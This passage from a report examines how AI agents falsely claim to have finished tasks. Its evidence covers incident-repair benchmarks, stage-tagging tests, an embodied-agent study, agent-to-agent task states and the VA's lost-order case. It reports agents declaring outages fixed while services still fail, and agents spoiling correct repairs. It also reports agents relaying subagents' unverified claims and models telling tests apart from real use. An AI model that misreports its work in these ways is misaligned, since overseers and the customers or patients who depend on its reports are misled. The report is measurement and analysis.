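| Fu and colleagues | Not graded | 26–59%, depending on the model |

The recovery figures differ so widely partly because the tests have different requirements. Fu and colleagues count a repair as failed if it would not survive a restart, and Clark and colleagues do not describe such a check. Older tests are even more lenient. ITBench, for example, counts an incident as repaired when its alert clears. A live company using that standard would be assuming that a cleared alert means the fault is fixed.

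### How often agents stop while the service is still failing

In the 3,000 runs of Incident-Arena, the agent declared that it had finished 2,675 times. In the other 325 it ran out of time or steps. The declarations divide roughly as follows:

- In 1,131 runs (42%), the service had recovered and the repair was safe.
- In 756 runs (28%), the service was still outside its normal limits.
- In the remaining 29% or so, the run failed for another reason, for example because the repair would not last.

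These shares are approximate because Fu and colleagues give two totals for the failed runs, 1,861 and 1,948. A company that closed an incident whenever one of these agents said it had finished would have closed more than a quarter of its incidents while customers still had trouble. That rate is about four times the 7% of false claims Advani counted in simulated service conversations, although these tasks were much harder.

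The agents seldom had trouble finding something useful to do, and took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they took every action in the researchers' solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. About half of these failures happened because the agent stopped too early. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the agent hadn't cleaned up damage the fault had caused, such as duplicated records. An on-call engineer who has found and corrected the faulty setting may be tempted to stop at the same point.

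In most of the other failures of this kind, the agent spoiled a correct repair by making further changes. In 145 runs it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it fixed the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Waiting longer before declaring an incident resolved may therefore not help. On 11 of 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took five minutes or longer. The slower agents may have been in more trouble. But Fu and colleagues recommend leaving the fix alone while checking it under load, which an agent fails to do if it changes more settings while it waits.

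When a task had two or three separate faults, agents often fixed one and stopped. In 595 runs they carried out only part of the solution. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

A smaller experiment shows how an agent can check its repair and still report a recovery that did not happen. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a program the agent could not reach restored the fault about once a second, which meant no repair could last. They also required the agent to state whether it had resolved the fault, and in 11 of 17 runs it said it had. The transcripts show that each false report followed a test write to the database that succeeded because it happened to fall within the second before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported doing so in all 17 runs.

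As with the test order at 03:06, the agent had real evidence, but only from one moment. Fu and colleagues built the experiment to see whether their checks would reject a false report, and the checks did so all 11 times. The researchers do not offer the experiment as a measure of how agents usually behave.

Eight of the models ran at the same five levels of reasoning effort. Their pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

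The 28% is not a reliable estimate for a real company. The researchers designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in the best models, and 13 of the 20 use the same chat system. An agent that mostly restarts crashed programs should do better. The tests used general coding agents rather than the products of Microsoft, AWS or PagerDuty, which have their own instructions and checks. The incidents were staged, so they show how often an agent stops too early but not how long a real outage would have lasted or what it would have cost.

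Human engineers also make mistakes, but they did far better than automated systems in the one comparison that Fu and colleagues cite. In DBA-Bench, a test on live databases, human administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Paging the wrong person

An agent can also finish its diagnosis too soon and wake someone who can't help. In one Incident-Arena task, logging in, counting unread messages and sending messages all become slow at about noon. A single setting in the cache, a store of recently used data, causes all three problems. An agent that stopped at the first symptom might page the team responsible for logins, and one that found all three symptoms but not their shared cause might page three teams.

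Suppose instead that the agent in the invented shop wrongly identifies the database as the cause at 03:06 and pages the database engineer. She gets up, spends 40 minutes on a healthy database, and goes back to bed. The outage continues, and the checkout engineer is still asleep because the agent acknowledged her incident at 03:01.

The diagnosis scores give some idea of how often this could happen. If the best combination in Clark and colleagues' test sent a page after each diagnosis, nearly three in ten pages would give a wrong or incomplete cause. For the worst combination, about six in ten would. Not all of those pages would wake the wrong person, since a diagnosis could name the right component and still fail for missing details. Fu and colleagues note that the weakest model on another test, ORCA-bench, gave an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

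The engineer may find it hard to trust even a correct diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* also cites Cloud-OpsBench, on which agents named the right cause 76% of the time but scored only 0.38 on a measure of whether they had the evidence to support it. An engineer who has just woken up must then either act on an unsupported answer or repeat the investigation.

Companies put up with many needless pages because an unattended outage is so much more expensive. If waking an engineer costs the equivalent of $200 in lost sleep and slower work the next day, and an outage left unattended until morning costs $5,000, then paging is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real outage is above 200 / 5,000, or 4%. A company that followed this rule could reasonably send 20 needless pages for each useful one.

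The calculation leaves out how those 20 pages affect an engineer's response to the next one. Once she learns that an agent's pages are nearly always needless, she may start ignoring them, and she will be right nearly every time. This *alert fatigue* lowers the value of every later page, including the accurate ones, so the true threshold should be higher than 4%, though nobody can calculate it without knowing how quickly engineers lose trust in the pages.

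Paging companies offer ways to limit needless pages. PagerDuty lets customers mark incidents as low urgency so that they don't wake anyone, and it can hold back notifications for between two and 15 minutes in case a fault clears by itself. These features suggest that needless pages are a common complaint, but they don't show how much trust is lost as a result. A company that delays or downgrades an agent's pages because earlier ones were wrong will also respond more slowly when a later one is right, and PagerDuty does not escalate low-urgency incidents to a second person if the first ignores them.

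### Security alerts that an agent closes as harmless

Security software produces alerts too, for example when an employee logs in from an unfamiliar country. Most have an innocent explanation, so a company may use an agent to investigate them and close the harmless ones. Closing an alert is a claim that the agent has finished investigating it and that nobody needs to act.

If an agent wrongly reports that a server is repaired, orders keep failing and somebody notices by morning. A wrongly closed alert about a stolen password is harder to catch, because the systems keep working and the thief has good reason to stay hidden. The company may find out months later, perhaps from a customer whose data has turned up for sale, and may never connect the theft with one closed alert among thousands. Silence is also less informative here than in a support chat, where it sometimes means the customer is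 satisfied, because an undetected intruder looks the same as a false alarm.

When an agent passes on a harmless alert, a security analyst reads it and marks it as a waste of time. Attacks that the agent has mistakenly closed generate no such complaints, so a company that adjusts its agent according to complaints will teach it to close more alerts.

A high accuracy rate can hide missed attacks. In an invented example, a company gets 10,000 security alerts in a month, 20 of them real attacks, and the agent closes 9,500 alerts, including four of the attacks. The agent is right about 99.96% of the alerts it closes, but it has missed a fifth of the attacks.

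Checking a small random sample of the 9,500 closed alerts would probably miss all four attacks. An analyst who re-examined 200 alerts would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one. Re-examining 2,000 would raise the chance to about 61%, but it would take ten times the work, so the analysts would save much less time.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for security alerts, but the approve and deny buttons in that mode appear only for changes to Azure systems. An agent that closes an alert as harmless may not be changing an Azure system, so a person may not see the decision before it takes effect. Microsoft offers separate controls for other actions, but companies have to set them up.

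The company could also stage attacks, as the researchers staged faults, and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes. If it closed four out of 20, the company would know it had a problem. The staged attacks would have to look real, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 would be guessing. Fu and colleagues wrote their own instructions to avoid hinting that the task was a test, and the company would need to take similar care.

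## Medical orders that looked sent but never arrived

A lost medical order, like a wrongly closed security alert, can go unnoticed for months. In one American case, though, staff found the lost orders and recorded what had happened to the patients. The software was an ordinary hospital records system, not an AI agent, but the case is relevant to agents because clinicians assumed their orders had arrived when they saw no error message, and because reviewers counted the harm.

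In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, introduced a new electronic health record at its Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington. Clinicians use the system, made by Cerner (later Oracle Cerner), to keep notes and to order tests, treatments and appointments. By June 2021 it had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

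### From the order screen to the unknown queue

One of the affected patients was a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. An order like this could get lost in four steps:

1. The clinician chose a location for the appointment from a drop-down list. The list included locations that the software had not matched to that type of order.
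2. The clinician signed the order. The system accepted it and showed no warning.
3. Because the location had no match, the system put the order in a list called the "unknown queue" instead of sending it to the clinic.
4. The clinic's schedulers never saw the order, so nobody booked the appointment.

The clinician had no reason to check, and hospital staff could not open the queue themselves. The VA's older records system handled the same mistake more safely because it warned the clinician and would not accept a signature on an invalid order.

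Patients noticed the problem first, four days after the launch, when some of them asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the missing orders to Cerner, and the next day the company's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. These patients could tell that they had no appointment, just as the telecom customers in Advani's data could test their own phones. But a patient can catch a missing order this way only if they know an appointment is due and are well enough to ask about it.

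VA OIG found that other Cerner customers had complained about the queue on a user forum as early as 2014, but it found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before the launch.

Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, disputed much of this. He said that VA staff had discussed the queue with Cerner in 2020, and that orders went unfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. Of the 11,043 lost orders, 8,531 were for radiology, and Remy said these came from walk-in patients and should not count as unfilled, which would leave 2,512. The inspectors replied that radiology staff had to deal with each of the radiology orders.

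Remy described the queue as a failsafe that catches orders the system can't deliver. He reported that hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep the queue once they knew how to use it. But the failsafe works only if somebody watches it, and the clinicians in Spokane did not know it existed.

### How reviewers graded the harm

In June 2021 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals, began a clinical review of 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians. Clinicians did the first review, and physicians did a second review of some of the orders. Hospital staff then reviewed the cases again and arranged the missing care. The reviewers graded the effect of the delay and identified 149 adverse events.

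| Grade | Definition | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | The veteran with depression had no follow-up and needed psychiatric admission |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A patient never received compression stockings and needed urgent care for swollen legs |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for treatment and education |

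Most of the 149 events therefore involved a delay without a recorded injury. The total counts events, not patients, and one patient had 29 orders in the queue. The inspectors did not independently verify the data. About 12% of the lost orders that the reviewers assessed led to harm, but they assessed only about an eighth of the lost orders, so the overall share is unknown.

The link between a lost order and an injury can be uncertain too. The veteran with depression denied any suicidal thoughts at the first appointment. Six weeks later, two weeks after the follow-up was due, the patient phoned a crisis line from a park and described a plan to use a razor. A psychiatrist might or might not have noticed the decline at the follow-up.

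The minor grade may understate the harm in some cases. Inspectors found in the diabetes patient's record that in April 2022, more than a year after the order for diabetes treatment went missing, a new doctor had again described the diabetes as uncontrolled and had diagnosed kidney disease caused by it. The kidney disease might have developed anyway, but "no injury" is a doubtful description of this case.

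The two rounds of clinical review took more than 450 hours, and a hospital leader estimated that staff spent another 597 hours on their own review and on providing the missing care. That comes to about 49 minutes per order. Monitoring the queue took another 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022, or roughly six hours a week at one hospital.

The Veterans Health Administration rated the risk from the unknown queue as major in severity, frequent, and very difficult to detect. A company could rate an agent's false completion claims on the same three scales, because a common error that somebody notices within minutes may do less harm than a rare one that stays hidden for a year.

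### Fixes that left orders behind

In September 2021, 11 months after the first report, Oracle Cerner finished removing the unmatched locations from the list. In February 2022 it added a warning for clinicians who chose one anyway. From March, hospital staff could list the queue's contents themselves instead of relying on a daily report from a company employee.

On 23 June 2022 the official in charge of the records program told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522 orders across six hospitals. Both figures could be right, because Remy later gave 28 as the average for Mann-Grandstaff alone, which had worked on the problem longest. But hundreds of orders were still waiting at other sites when the official said the work was complete.

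In February 2023, VA OIG closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue and its fixes, recording it as implemented. A month later, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *EHRM Sprint Report* (2023) listed the repairs to the queue as only partly in place. Some orders were also failing without reaching the queue, so even a hospital that emptied it every day could miss them. The department planned to search for these orders with software that flags unusual patterns in the ordering process.

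A related fault affected a patient in Columbus, Ohio, who missed a mental health appointment. The system failed to add the missed appointment to a queue that prompts staff to reschedule. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later. VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* criticises the patient's mental health care as well as the software error.

In October 2022 the VA warned 41,500 veterans that the system might have delayed their care, according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023* (2022). The VA paused new launches in 2023 and resumed them in April 2026. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence says in MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026) that the VA now watches order queues more closely and has had no critical patient safety issues since the 2026 launches.

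Lawrence may be right, but this is the department's own account. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations* (2026) lists an independent assessment of how the system works in practice among the still-open recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Keeping an order open until someone confirms it

The usual safeguard against lost orders is *closed-loop follow-up*, in which an order stays open until the people who have to act on it confirm that they did. This applies the end-to-end argument to medicine, because the confirmation comes from the clinic and not from the software that carried the order. A full loop needs a confirmation at each stage:

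| Stage | Referral to a specialist | Scan or laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The specialist's clinic accepts or declines the referral | The department confirms that it has the order |
| Care | The clinic records that the patient came | The department records that it did the test |
| Findings | The specialist reports back to the referring clinician | The department sends the result to the ordering clinician |
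| Next step | The referring clinician reads the report and arranges any further care | The ordering clinician reads the result, informs the patient and arranges any further care |

The first row would have exposed the unknown queue, but only if somebody had also set a deadline, because a clinic can't decline an order it never received. If the clinic has neither accepted nor declined the order within, say, two working days, the order has to go back to the clinician as a problem. Otherwise the clinician can't tell whether the order was lost or the clinic is still arranging the appointment.

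The prosthetics service at the Department of Veterans Affairs has a simple version of this check. Every day, according to the department, the service's chief reviews a report of orders that lack a "filler ID", a number the receiving system assigns when it accepts an order. An order without the number has probably not arrived, even if the clinician's screen showed it as sent.

Specialists often don't report back to the clinician who referred the patient. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* cites studies in which they gave that clinician no feedback on 15% to 45% of referrals. It recommends that the records system automatically notify the referring clinician when a referral changes status. The clinician then doesn't have to remember to ask, but the notice will be wrong if the recorded status is wrong.

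*Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* measured how often doctors and patients followed radiologists' recommendations for further care. The researchers took the recommendations from a dedicated field in radiology reports on tests that primary care clinicians had ordered. They then searched the patients' records for evidence of each recommended action and found that one in seven had not happened.

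That rate comes from a single institution with its own records system. Some of the missing actions may have happened without anyone recording them, which would make the true rate lower. The researchers counted a loop as closed once the recommended action had taken place, and a stricter definition would leave more loops open. For example, if a radiologist found a lump in the thyroid and recommended a specialist, the loop closed when the patient saw the specialist, even if nobody found out whether the lump was cancerous.

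Missing paperwork can also make completed care look unfinished. Legis1 reports that the GAO examined 357,299 behavioral health referrals at the VA and found no record of a first visit for 118,373 of them, or 33%. Some of these patients may well have seen a therapist whose notes never reached the VA. Under a strict closed-loop rule, staff would have to check each of these referrals with the patient or the therapist, which would take a great deal of time.

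Clinics use closed-loop systems when they are part of ordinary work. In *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning*, clinics logged about one referral a week before they introduced an electronic closed-loop pathway and about 853 a week several months later. Clinicians had almost certainly been referring patients by other means before, so most of the increase is probably due to better recording. The count also doesn't measure how many patients reached the second clinic.

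### The VA's AI tools

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the VA's inspectors studied how clinical staff used generative AI. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes two chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, and a pilot of Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts clinical notes. The VA had a way for staff to report problems with the scribe and a way to spot patterns in those problems, but it had neither for the chat tools, which clinicians were already using.

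The VA has also introduced ChatEHR, a chatbot that has answered more than 53,000 questions about the records system, according to FedScoop's *VA’s EHRM oversight holes must be addressed, House Republican says*. FedScoop describes all four tools as drafting text or answering questions, not as placing orders, tracking referrals or handling patients' messages on their own. If so, the clinician still has to place the order, and the clinic's confirmation matters as much as before. Reporting problems with the scribe may improve its notes but does not confirm that an order has arrived.

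Neither article mentions a patient harmed because an AI agent falsely claimed to have finished a task. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, since the tools they discuss are not agents of that kind. The inspectors also found that the VA has no process for identifying records made with AI so it can look for safety problems later. If an AI tool delayed care, reviewers might find the delay without learning that the tool was involved.

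### If an agent had placed the order

Suppose the psychiatrist in Spokane had asked an AI agent to arrange the follow-up appointment. The agent chooses an unmatched location, the records system accepts the order, and the agent replies, "The follow-up is booked for four weeks from today."

The agent would have made the same mistake as the clinicians in the real case, taking the lack of an error message as success. Checking the agent's record of actions would not help much, since it would show a signed order and no warning. Somebody would have to look in the clinic's appointment book, which is the system of record for this task.

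But the agent's reply claims more than the records system showed the clinicians. VA OIG describes the system's acceptance of an order as false feedback, and it did mislead people, but the system never showed that a patient had an appointment. The clinicians inferred that the clinic would arrange one. The agent makes that inference itself and reports it as fact, so a psychiatrist who might have asked the clinic about an order has even less reason to ask about an appointment that is already "booked".

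The agent's errors could also be harder to trace. The records system followed a fixed rule, so a location without a match failed every time, and removing it from the list prevented the same mistake for every clinician. The system also kept undelivered orders in a queue, so staff could find them months later and assess what had happened to the patients. An agent might choose the wrong location once and the right one the next time. It might also report an appointment without placing any order, which would leave nothing in the queue to find.

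## Agents that report completion to another agent or system

A second agent that receives a message saying an appointment is "booked" simply starts its own task, whereas a psychiatrist who reads the same message may notice weeks later that the patient never came.

The travel company might divide a refund among three agents. The first pays the customer her $180, the second marks the booking as settled in the accounts, and the third writes to the hotel to recover the money. If the first agent falsely reports that it has paid, the other two can still do their work correctly and report it truthfully. The accounts then agree with the false report. An employee who looks up the booking there will find it settled, and has to check the payment service to learn that the customer received nothing.

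### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard backed by Google and other companies, gives agents built by different companies a common way to pass tasks to each other. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque" to one another, and its goals include letting them cooperate without access to each other's internals. A calling agent may therefore see another agent's status and output but not which tools it used. The OverclaimBench researchers compared agents' reports with a record of their actions, but a calling agent without such a record could not.

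The agent that receives a task also reports the task's state. According to teaching material from VIPS, this agent streams status updates to the caller, and a webhook can notify the caller when the task completes. That notification can start the next agent.

Version 1.0 of the protocol has nine states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The definitions below mostly follow Google Cloud's developer reference page *REST Resource*.

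| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, once it has the information |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs credentials | Yes, once it has them |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error | No |
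| Cancelled | Someone cancelled the task before completion | No |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | No |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Unclear |

The definition of "completed" includes no test of success, so in practice it means the agent considers its work successful. An agent that is unsure whether a payment went through could choose "input required" and ask, but only if it recognises that it is unsure.

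A completed task cannot be resumed. Documentation from Corti, whose software supports the protocol, describes the four final states as immutable. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a caller that tries to subscribe to updates on a finished task gets an error. If the payment service rejects the refund an hour after the first agent reported "completed", that agent can't change the state to "failed", and the caller has to create a new task. This resembles Zendesk's rule for closed tickets, with the added danger that the agent starting the new task may have no information about what the previous one did.

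The reported state can also change on its way to the caller. Corti's software offers two ways of carrying A2A messages, and one of them converts "authorisation required" into "failed" and includes a message describing the reason. A caller that reads only the state would give up on a task that was waiting for credentials.

### Models that name the wrong stage

These states are useful to a caller only if the agent picks the right one. Wang and colleagues tested this on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench by adding one instruction, which told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task. The four tags meant that the agent still needed information, was ready to act but had changed nothing, had changed something but not finished, or had nothing left to do. To find the correct tag for a message, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh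 copy of the simulation and read its state. They could not distinguish the first two stages this way, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

Eleven models ran on the full set of tasks. Four of them ignored the instruction nearly every time, with tags on at most 10.1% of the messages that needed one. The other seven added a tag to at least 93.2%. The results for four generations of OpenAI's models show how the errors moved:

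| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The older models were nearly always wrong partway through a task, and the newest was wrong about half the time once the task was done. Two other recent models were also right less often after completion than partway through. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 74.1% to 63.8%, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 94.7% to 63.6%.

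In a chain of agents, these errors would cause different problems. Among the five models that did worst partway through a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags at that point were for a stage before the first change. A second agent that reads "ready, nothing changed yet" may carry out the same change again. The other 10% to 18% of wrong tags were "completed", which would make the next agent start too early. If an agent has finished but reports that work remains, the next agent waits.

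GPT-6 Astra's low score after completion may partly reflect a stricter standard. As with the transfers to human staff described earlier, the model often withheld the "completed" tag when the customer had not confirmed that the problem was solved. Excluding transfers, it used the tag at none of the 42 points where the task was done but the customer had not yet written something like "it works now". This is defensible when a customer is in the conversation, but between two agents there may be nobody to confirm the fix, so the first agent might never report completion.

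The scores for the two newest OpenAI models also depend on how a program reads the tags. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The researchers' original program wasn't built to handle the wrapper and scored GPT-6 Astra at 0% for every stage. The table shows the scores after the researchers removed the wrapper. A receiving agent with an equally strict program would have received no usable report from GPT-6 Astra, even though the model named the right stage every time it was partway through a task.

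Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in which they could place a question about the stage at any point. Here too, most models reported much less reliably partway through than at the end, but mainly because they left out the tag or called another tool when they should have reported. Telling the models the correct stage barely helped. Nine models produced a single marker in the last reply correctly 99.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a tag at each stage.

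Claude Opus 5 gave the right tag in 98.8% of the finished StageIF scenarios, so the weakness it showed at the end of the telecom tasks does not appear in every setting.

An agent can also report the same completion more than once. In one version of StageIF, the customer thanked the assistant after it had reported completion. The instructions did not call for another completion tag, but seven of nine models added one at least 90% of the time. If a workflow starts a new job for each "completed" it receives, the agent's reply to a thank-you could start the job a second time.

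### When another system takes over the last step

In a chain, each agent typically does part of the work and leaves the rest to another agent or system. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects the agent's report. In their scripts, the first of two steps had succeeded and the second had not yet been done. For example, the assistant might have moved a meeting but not yet notified the participants.

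In one version, the model kept the tool for the second step and the responsibility for completing it. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and added a field that assigned the pending step to another system. The task was in the same state in both versions, so the correct tag was still "something has changed but the task is not finished". Nine models gave about 2,100 responses to each version.

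| | The model keeps the second step | Another system takes the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a stage tag | 30.7% | 75.8% |
| Responses that falsely said "completed" | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| False "completed" as a share of all tags | 20% | 85% |

The rate of false reports rose for every model, by between 9.2 and 87.6 percentage points. Part of the increase came from models that had left out the tag before and now supplied one. But the tags also became much less accurate, as the last row shows.

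Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models believed the participants had been told. The instructions defined "completed" to mean that the task is finished, and a model may have taken this to mean that it had nothing left to do itself. If so, its report would be true of its own share of the work.

The ambiguity matters in A2A because a state belongs to a particular task. "Completed" is correct if the caller asked the agent only to move the meeting, but false if the caller also asked it to make sure that everyone knows. In the second case, the caller may tell the organiser that all the participants have been notified, when they might never be if the second system is down or never received the request.

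The first experiment changed two things at once, so the researchers tested eight models in a follow-up that varied the two changes separately. They also varied whether the feedback in the conversation suggested that the matter was resolved or that there was a problem. That made eight combinations, each in three wordings. The second step was still undone in all of them.

Withdrawing the tool made every model report more often and falsely say "completed" more often, in all three wordings. Some of the additional reports were correct, so the share of fully correct responses also rose or stayed about the same, with changes of 0.3 to 18.7 points. Assigning the step to another system also increased reports and false claims of completion, but its effect on correct responses varied by model. The feedback had no consistent effect.

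The follow-up shows that the false reports did not come only from the sentence about another system. It doesn't settle what "completed" meant in those reports, since a model without the tool might also conclude that it has nothing left to do. Each result is also an average over the other two factors, so the effect of withdrawing the tool includes cases where another system had taken over the step.

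Whatever the models meant by their false reports, the condition that produced the most of them is common when agents work in a chain. A company that divides work among specialised agents will often tell the first agent which agent does the next job, and give the first agent no tool for doing that job itself.

### Asking the agent again

A calling agent that doubts a report could ask the first agent to state the stage again. Wang and colleagues found that this works when the report is missing. When models left the stage tag out of their replies, the researchers asked for the stage in a separate request. Of 2,654 such requests, 98.12% produced the right answer, although the right answer was always that the agent still needed information.

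Researchers questioned six models that had wrongly reported "completed" partway through a task. All 820 answers were "completed" again. Deleting the original "completed" tag from the conversation before asking made almost no difference, with at most 0.6% of any model's answers correct. The models were therefore probably not just copying the earlier tag.

The two tests used different conversations and stages, so they do not measure how much harder a wrong report is to repair than a missing one. But a caller gains little information by asking twice and getting the same answer, because in this test the second answer matched the first whether or not the task was done. The researchers did not test whether a different model would have detected the error, though Advani's judges did poorly at a similar task.

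### Work that is finished but never reported

An agent can also do the work and fail to report it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Done, But Not Sure*, using agents that control a body in a simulated house. Their tasks included approaching an object, turning on a lamp and checking whether something was open. The agents saw only through a camera at the body's position, and nothing told them whether an action had worked. Each run was supposed to end with a report, which the software compared with the actual state of the house.

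The researchers tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks. Two of them, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, while InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it used up its steps without reporting. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house.

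Agents that reported correctly usually did so within a step or two of reaching the goal, so more time would probably not have helped the ones that kept going. Better control of the body would probably not have helped either, at least for InternVL3.5-38B. When the researchers told the agents whether their path was blocked or an object was too far away, that model ran into obstacles much less often but still failed to report about as often.

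Other models had the opposite problem. Judged by the state of the house, Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success in 69.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of the false reports came when the agent had made no progress. The researchers could not tell whether the models misjudged the scene or used the report to end the run.

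An agent that finishes a task without reporting it does less damage than one that falsely claims to have finished, if the only result is a delay. But a caller that receives no report will eventually stop waiting and may assign the task again. If the task was to turn on a lamp, the second agent will find it already on and have nothing to do, but if the task was to issue a refund, repeating it will pay the customer twice.

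These results come from a simulator and models that have mostly been superseded. The agents also had to judge the state of the house from images, which is harder than reading a database. An office agent with access to the bookings record should recognize more often that it has succeeded, though GPT-6 Astra's telecom results suggest that even a very capable model can finish a task and still report that work remains.

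### False claims across five stages

Each added stage is another opportunity for a false claim. Suppose a chain has five stages, and each stage's claim has a 7% chance of being false, the average in Advani's customer-service data, regardless of the others. The chance of at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.93⁵ = 30.4%

With the 11% rate for airline tasks, it would be 44%.

Errors at different stages of a real chain are unlikely to be independent. The stages may use the same model, which will tend to make the same mistakes, and they all work on the same case, which may be unusually hard. In the telecom tests, errors clustered strongly within single runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong stage in about 26% of its reports partway through a task. If those errors were independent, at most 7% (0.26 × 0.26) of runs with two or more such reports would have had all of them wrong, but 18% did. The reports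 in each run came from one agent over time, but several agents that share a model and a case could well behave similarly.

If 7% of claims at each stage are false, fewer chains contain a false claim when the false claims cluster in the same chains. If the five claims in a chain are always all true or all false, only 7% of chains are affected, but each of those has five false claims. If no chain ever has more than one false claim, 35% of chains are affected. The average is 0.35 false claims per chain in both cases. Independent stages give 30%, which is close to the 35% maximum.

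The rate may not stay at 7%, however. After a false claim, later agents work from a wrong record and will probably make more false claims. This adds false claims to chains that already contain one, but it does not increase the number of such chains. That number rises only if agents also make more false claims when all earlier claims were true.

The delegation experiment is one reason to expect that, and another is that agents inside a chain often have no customer to correct them. When Wang and colleagues ran the telecom tasks without a customer, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks after signalling that it was done, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. They caution that a zero score alone doesn't prove a false completion claim. Both models also have newer successors. Still, the 7% from conversations with a customer may be too low for agents working on their own.

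The sum also leaves out how much damage a false claim does and whether a later agent catches it, for instance because that agent needs a payment number that does not exist.

### Claims that a main agent passes on

When one agent starts several subagents and summarises their results, the user sees only the summary. The main agent can then pass on a subagent's false claim without misreporting its own work.

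Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, contains some evidence that an agent can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. Before publication, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It wrote that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. It also recommended acknowledging that Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had only limited coverage of settings with several agents.

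Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said that it plans to analyse such settings in future. It did not publish the measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how often Opus 5 passes on unchecked claims. The published account is also secondhand, because it is Mythos 5's summary. Mythos 5 could send out subagents during the review, so the summary may also include claims that it did not check, although Anthropic's staff had access to the same internal discussions.

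The same document reports that Opus 5 is substantially better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. If the subagents are also Opus 5, they should make fewer false claims, but this does not make the main agent check their reports. In OverclaimBench, incomplete reviews were more likely to mislead the reader when subagents had done part of the reading.

In a later system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. If that extends to messages from other agents, one agent could write that a manager had approved a refund, and the next could pay it even though no manager had seen the request.

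## Handoff designs and what tests of them show

An agent that is told that something was approved or completed needs a way to confirm it outside the conversation. For the travel company's refund, a program can look up the payment before any later step starts.

### A refund ticket that waits for evidence

Suppose the company rebuilds its process so that the agent can no longer set a ticket to "solved". The new handoff has six steps:

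1. The agent submits a claim with evidence: the ticket and booking numbers, the payment service's reference for the refund, the actions it took, and anything that remains to be done.
2. A program looks up the booking and the payment, using its own access to both systems. It uses the agent's reference only to find the refund. It then confirms that the amount is $180, that the refund belongs to this booking, and that there is exactly one.
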